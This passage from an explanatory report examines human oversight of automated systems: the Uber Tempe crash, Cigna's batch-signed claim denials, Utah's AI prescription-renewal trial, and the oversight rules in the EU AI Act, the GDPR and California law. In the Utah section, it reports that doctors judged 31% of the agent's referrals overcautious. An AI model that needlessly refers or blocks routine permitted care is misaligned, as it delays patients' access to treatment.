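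Removing the block alone would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Recognising her earlier would have made much more difference. In Uber's simulation, the software it was using six months after the crash began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

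### Watching the road or being called back to it

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve with a clear view of her 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed just over two seconds to stop under full braking. That left someone watching the road nearly two seconds after the curve to hit the brake, and longer if they had spotted her sooner. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

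It wouldn't have been enough for someone who first had to be called back to the task. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, plus two for the car to stop, the alert would have had to come about five seconds before impact. It came a fifth of a second before. Five seconds before impact, the system had only detected an unknown object that it predicted would stay still. The estimate is based on a single, less urgent takeover, and she might have reacted faster in an emergency.

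The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and a driver would have had to begin full braking within about 0.4 seconds to stop in time. The automatic brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of the versions without any reaction from the driver, and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

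Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a standard car of the same model, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber had removed the automatic brakes, a safety module, and relied on a person instead. Uber solved the interference problem before resuming testing that December.

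### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the first lap. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

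The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

The employee broke a clear rule after completing at least three weeks of training and driving the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. This tendency grows as the system improves. Deliberately watching a show is more than a lapse of attention, but it would have been very difficult in a car that needed constant corrections.

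She wasn't the only operator to break Uber's phone policy. Uber caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely reviewed the recordings from its in-car cameras, usually only after someone reported a problem. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and the company gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Neither reason concerns how often the driving system made dangerous mistakes, which is the evidence staged autonomy would require. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General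 Motors' Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB considered the second person another observer and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. It didn't estimate how likely a second person was to have prevented this crash, and someone typing on a laptop might also have missed Herzberg. But the driver would have found it harder to watch television for 39 minutes with a colleague beside her.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and explicitly assigned the passenger to monitor the road as well. A new camera system alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift and reduced the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gave everyone, including pedestrians, more time to react.

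### Remote staff who answer the car's questions

If a driverless taxi can't tell whether a lane is closed or how to get past a parked lorry, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The assistant isn't expected to watch for pedestrians or brake in an emergency, so the job is closer to that of a consultant on Feng and colleagues' scale than to that of the operator in Tempe.

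This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the assistant starts work only when a question arrives. It also requires fewer people. If 1,000 taxis each send one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes, that is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, or full-time work for about 33 people. Watching every car continuously would take 1,000 people, most of whom would have nothing to do at any given moment.

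The arrangement only works if the car can handle the emergency itself. At 45 mph, a car covers 20 metres a second. If a remote driver responded as slowly as the Tempe operator did to her earlier alert, the car would travel 60 metres before the driver braked, even with no delay in the video link. The connection can also fail completely.

A 2018 order by Arizona's governor required companies testing fully driverless cars to declare that their vehicles could reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system failed. This meant a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Uber didn't have to submit this declaration because its cars had an operator inside.

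But stopping isn't always safe. In a 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of drone operators, describes a Cruise taxi that braked halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The taxi stopped in the intersection, where the other car hit it, and passengers in both were injured. Cummings also writes that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of cars with human drivers, and that many makes sometimes braked hard for no obvious reason. Uber's concern about false alarms was therefore reasonable, although the company reported no increase in them after it removed the one-second block and tested at up to 25 mph.

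A car that has stopped safely can still cause trouble for others. Some stopped cars blocked streets for hours or kept emergency vehicles out, and companies set up remote centres and rapid-response teams partly to clear these cars. In one case, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote centre and trapped another driver in a traffic jam.

Such failures also undermine the staffing calculation, which assumes that questions arrive fairly evenly. If 200 of the 1,000 taxis asked for help at the same moment, the last would wait about 12 minutes for one of the 33 assistants. That wait would be a nuisance for cars standing at the kerb, but disastrous for cars that needed an assistant's answer in order to brake.

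## Doctors who sign off on automated medical decisions

Medicine already has a legal definition of a qualified operator. A doctor trains for years, compared with at least three weeks for the operator in Tempe, and then needs a licence, which the state can withdraw. A law on medical software can therefore require a licensed doctor to make the decision. The licence gives the doctor something to lose and shows that they once learned enough medicine to practise, but it doesn't show that they opened the patient's file, had time to read it, or could disagree with the software without annoying their employer.

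### 1.2 seconds per claim

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a doctor employed by the insurer has to review the claim first. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled this step. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and sent the mismatches to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening any patient records. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

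Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors signed off on more than 300,000 automated claim denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

Cigna allowed much more time for other decisions. Its target was four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before an expensive treatment, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

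Cigna had a financial reason not to hire more doctors to review claims. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more. Batch signing let the company deny those claims cheaply. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

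Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It also disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain. The reporting doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Many may have followed the terms of the patient's plan, but the doctors' signatures provide almost no evidence either way.

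Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In 2025, the judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead because Cigna's own terms require a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

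Another plaintiff left the case through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, so two remained. The parties were still gathering evidence later that month. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the parties had agreed to share depositions with a similar class action in Connecticut. The court had not yet decided whether signing a batch of denials counts as a doctor's review.

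### What California requires of the deciding clinician

The California law *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) applies to insurers that use AI, an algorithm or any "other software tool" to judge medical necessity, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software isn't an algorithm.

Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician may do this, or another licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. A licence alone is not enough, since a dermatologist may not be competent to judge a request for heart surgery. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their medical history.

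A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly meet this minimum standard of evidence. But the law sets no minimum time, only maximums of five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for a claim reviewed after treatment. It also doesn't require clinicians to record which documents they opened. The insurer must explain its clinical reasons for a denial and give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible, but software could draft the reasons.

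A minimum review time would be easy to evade, because a doctor can leave a file open and do something else. Regulators could learn more by comparing the number of denials with the hours worked, and a doctor with 121,000 denials in two months would stand out. SB 1120 lets them inspect the software and fine insurers.

The law requires a clinician for refusals but not for approvals. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But when the decision is whether to prescribe a drug, a wrong approval can injure the patient.

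### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

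A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and decides whether a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days is appropriate. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The trial began with about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The list includes vitamin D and laxatives, but also drugs with more potential for harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

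The agent must hand a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. It must also hand over the case if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

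This is staged autonomy, because doctors withdraw step by step. In Phase One, a doctor is in the loop and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the agent issues renewals itself and a doctor reviews all of them afterwards. In Phase Three, doctors review only a sample.

Utah uses a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose app has written new acne prescriptions since October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

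| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| **Drugs covered** | about 190 | 8, all applied to the skin |
| **Doctor approves before issue** | first 250 patients | first 100 patients |
| **Doctor reviews every case afterwards** | next 1,000 patients | next 400 patients |
| **Doctor reviews a monthly sample** | 5–10% | at least 10% |
| **Patients reviewed before issue, per drug** | about 1.3 | 12.5 |

News reports described a stricter first phase for Doctronic than the signed agreement requires. According to Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug category. The agreement requires review for 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least nine categories, so the reported rule would have meant at least 2,250 reviews.

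An agent's good record with one drug is weak evidence of how it will handle another. If most of the first 250 patients want blood pressure tablets, the agent could reach the second phase without a doctor ever having checked how it handles flecainide.

Even for the average case, 250 patients is a small sample. If doctors found no serious errors among them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 serious errors among 20,000 patients.

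The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) makes "consistent safety" a condition for moving on, in addition to the number of patients. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no pass mark, so officials have to decide what counts as safe after seeing the results, while the company waits to expand.

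A doctor's review can still help after a prescription has been renewed. If the doctor notices a week later that a patient shouldn't be taking a drug, most of a 90-day supply is still in the bottle and someone can phone the patient. The review comes too late if the first few tablets cause the harm.

Sampling protects individual patients much less. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them contain a serious error. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. With either sample, even a perfect reviewer would typically miss at least nine of the ten errors. Sampling is mainly useful for noticing that the agent has become worse.

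### What the first five months measured

Utah published results from the first five months in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the rest. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 100 requests, that gives:

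| | Doctor found renewal appropriate or referral unnecessary | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent recommended renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| **Agent referred to a doctor** | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| **Total** | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The 91% agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds because most renewals are routine. Of the roughly 26 cases in which a doctor saw a reason for more caution, the agent would have renewed 6.5, or one in four. Those renewals would not necessarily have harmed anyone, since a doctor might, for example, have wanted only a new blood test. By about the third month, the disagreements Doctronic had reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,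 the state's web page on the trial.

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually disagreed with the first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor accepted it. But because second doctors reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the agent, their reviews could only raise the rate. They would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first doctors accepted if they had reviewed those too.

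The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals from the information the agent had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the agent and the doctor would both have missed it, and this would have counted as agreement in the results. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the trial. It also says that an independent evaluation has begun and that doctors agree with the agent as often as with each other.

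The trial was still in Phase One about seven months after it started. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many referrals overcautious. Tuning could spare patients needless delays, but the 91% figure applies to the agent before tuning, and an agent that refers fewer cases may miss more that need a doctor. Staged autonomy requires new measurements after such a change, and ideally a return to the earlier phase.

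### Who answers for a renewal

Doctronic is responsible for monitoring its agent, and harmed patients can still sue the company. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to the same standard as a physician. The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct against Doctronic for renewals that follow the agreement.

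It made the same promise to any doctor who relies on the agent and serves only as the named prescriber. Such a doctor need not have any contact with the patient. Once the agent issues renewals alone, a pharmacist can receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never seen the case and, unlike the doctors at Cigna, did not even have to click to sign off.

According to TechTarget's summary of her paper *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also worries that companies may greatly change a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state has since had the terms updated to clarify liability, according to its slides.

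Utah's medical regulators learned of the trial only after it had started. In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for Phase One, but it doesn't address what happens once doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

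The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, urging it to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's AI now does so. The company's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the agency for permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

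HealthDay reports that Utah kept the trial but removed two drugs from the list. The state also changed how it sets up new trials. Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. In October, the state also approved a second system for renewing prescriptions, from August AI, and one that plans pelvic floor exercises, from Expect Fitness. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. August AI's system screens patients for suicidal thoughts and serves only stable adults, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is bringing in outside evaluators.

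### Does a doctor improve the result?

Utah judges its agent by how often doctors agree with it, which assumes that the doctors are right. Trials in which the correct answer is known can test that assumption.

Decades ago, American clinics adopted software that helps radiologists by marking suspicious areas on mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared the readings of 271 radiologists, who detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. That software was far weaker than current AI, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

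In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. A random half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in addition to their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors who could use it gained little.

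The comparison favoured the AI in two ways. The researchers wrote its prompts carefully, while the doctors had no special training in using it. Someone had also already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors didn't measurably improve the AI's answers. Both trials used a model from 2023. Newer models are much stronger, so doctors now probably have less to add on written cases like these.

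A doctor's sign-off is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, and an average score doesn't show whether it does. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received ordinary advice from ChatGPT, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, so the doctors followed at least some of the bad advice despite their training. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with the faulty advice did worse than they would have without it.

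The best evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI first scored the mammogram. One radiologist read the low-scoring images and two read the high-scoring ones, with the AI's marks to help them. In the final results, published in 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

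In MASAI, AI selected which images would get more human attention, but radiologists still read every image. Utah's agent does some of the same sorting when it refers a case to a doctor. MASAI shows that AI helps radiologists, but it does not show whether radiologists improve on AI, because it had no group in which AI decided alone.

### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

A study of colonoscopies gives some support to Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skills they no longer use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI highlights possible polyps on screen during the examination. Once it was introduced, the doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

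The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes over the same months could have caused the drop. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (about 1,380, including those with AI), and busier doctors may have spent less time on each. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

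The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. A change in patients or workload would explain this better than loss of skill alone, because the doctors had the AI's help.

Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the skill. A lapse in attention seems more likely, and might be easier to reverse. To find out which it is, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it for several weeks. If detection in the AI group recovered within days, the problem was attention.

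## What European and Californian law require of the human overseer

Recruiters, loan officers and most other people who oversee AI at work have no equivalent of a medical licence to show that they once learned the job, so the European Union's AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do. The list applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants.

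Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to appoint those people.

Suppose a hospital group receives 600 applications for ten administrative jobs. It buys a system that reads the CVs, then scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then decides whom to interview.

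The high-risk rules apply to the hospital even though a recruiter checks the system's output. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human review doesn't change what the system is for.

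The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, but the exemption is narrow under the draft. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it could cover pointing a recruiter to relevant data, but not making a specific recommendation or evaluation. Software that checks a job advert for discriminatory wording would therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules, but the hospital's ranking system would not.

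### Five abilities, tried on a hiring system

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force since July 2026, which requires the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. No court has yet interpreted them, so the discussion of the hospital below is an interpretation of the text.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, the provider might tell her that it tested the system mostly on people with unbroken careers, and that scores are less reliable for applicants who took years off to raise children. It would hardly be enough for the provider to advertise 95% accuracy without saying for which applicants or compared with what.

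She must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. The doctors in Pakistan who followed the deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning on the screen. It would probably achieve more by hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion of the CV, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

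To interpret the output correctly, the recruiter has to know what an applicant's score of 71 measures and which parts of the CV produced it. A ranking from 1 to 600 can also suggest differences that don't exist. If the same applicant comes 25th on one run and 60th on the next, the provider should show broad bands, or at least a margin of error.

Article 14 requires that the recruiter can disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A button that moves an applicant up the list seems to provide this, but only for applicants she knows about. If she opens only the top 30 CVs, she will never use the button for the other 570. Reading all 600 at five minutes each would take 50 hours, and the hospital bought the system to avoid that work.

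A random sample is a reasonable compromise. If 5% of the 570 were as good as the shortlisted candidates, there would be about 28 of them. Reading 60 of the 570 would take five hours and turn up about three. That is enough to show the recruiter that something is wrong with the ranking, but the other 25 would still be rejected unless she had the list redone. Reversing a decision also takes time, so the hospital should hold rejection emails for a few days instead of letting the system send them overnight.

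Finally, the recruiter must be able to stop the system and leave it in a safe state. For hiring, this could mean that unprocessed applications go to a human queue and the hospital extends its deadline. A stop button that leaves half of the applicants rejected and the other half without an answer would not be safe.

All five are abilities, and Article 14 doesn't require the recruiter to use them or to approve each rejection before it takes effect. It therefore doesn't generally require a human in the loop, and a human on the loop can be enough if the oversight is effective and suits the risk.

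### What the employer has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the definition of a qualified operator. A trained recruiter who is allowed to change the shortlist on her own judgement would meet the requirement. An assistant who must write a justification for her manager every time she departs from the ranking arguably lacks authority, even if the software lets her do it.

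The article doesn't mention time for oversight. One can read that requirement into "support", since nobody can oversee 600 rankings in an hour, but an employer could dispute this reading. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures specified by the provider. A deployer can therefore give its staff only 30 seconds per applicant, even if the provider has built an excellent review screen.

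IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many firms point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who has the job but not whether that person can do it. The system's logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months, could be better evidence if they record which CVs the recruiter opened and how often she changed the ranking.

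The deployer must also tell applicants that it uses the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer can only discover such a risk if someone looks across many cases, for example to check whether the system ranks equally qualified women lower than men.

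### Two people for a face match

Article 14 does require prior approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches, and a reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten. One reviewer would let ten through, while two judging independently would let through only one. If the second reviewer saw the first's verdict and went along with half of the mistakes, five would get through. Even reviewers who never talk to each other will often struggle with the same lookalikes, so the number that get through is probably between one and ten.

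The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can get someone arrested or turned back at a border.

### The duties wait for the standards

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

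The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Late national authorities were another. Article 14 requires effective oversight but gives little detail on how to build it, and the standards should fill that gap. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

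Companies may deploy high-risk systems before the deadline. According to Mayer Brown, the new rules will apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hospital that installs its ranking system in November 2027 and does not change it could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. A provider that replaces an agent's underlying model every few months would find it harder to claim that nothing significant has changed.

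The oversight standard became a public draft in August 2026, and consultation ran until 7 October, according to DIN, the German standards body. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's contents, which come close to the conditions for a meaningful intervention. The draft has sections on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

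CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the end of 2026 as the target for the standards that support the Act. The two European standards bodies agreed to skip the usual final vote on a draft if the consultation on it went well. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, one standard met that target and became applicable on 14 October, but it covers companies' quality management.

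The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission released a draft on 19 May, with comments open until 23 June, but did not say when a final version would follow. These guidelines help a company determine whether it needs an overseer but don't explain what the overseer has to achieve. According to Interoperable Europe, the Commission also planned to issue guidance during 2026 on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI agency has already published its own interpretation of Article 14 in AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*.

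More time may not settle the hardest question, which is how an inspector could tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive and produce results for only one setting. A checklist can establish that the hospital's recruiter attended a course on automation bias, but to find out whether she resists it, someone has to give her a wrong ranking and see what she does.

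### When a score counts as the decision

Until December 2027, the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in hiring is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

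There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

Under the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines, revised in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if a company puts an employee at the end of the process and says that the employee decided. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

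The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative report about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

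The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried that counting only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated.

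The same reasoning could apply to the hospital's ranking system. If the recruiter nearly always interviews only the top 30, the ranking may count as the decision, even if she formally makes the choice. The judgment sets no threshold for how strong the reliance has to be. Agreement rates alone can't settle the question, because a diligent recruiter would also agree with a good ranking most of the time. A court would learn more from whether she read the CVs and whether she ever chose someone below the top 30.

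### California's definition of involvement

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology themselves define human involvement. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about hiring, pay, lending, housing, education and healthcare. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

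A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Signing insurance denials unread, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would fail the review requirement, however qualified the signer was.

Like SB 1120, California's law on health insurers, the regulations set no minimum time for human review. They are also narrower than an earlier draft, which would have covered technology that substantially helps a person to decide, for instance because its output is a key factor. Under the final version, an employer can rely heavily on a ranking and stay outside the rules if a knowledgeable person actually reviews the CVs and is free to disagree with the ranking. The same employer would have less legal certainty in Europe after the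 SCHUFA ruling.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | High-risk use | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Technology that replaces human judgement in a significant decision |
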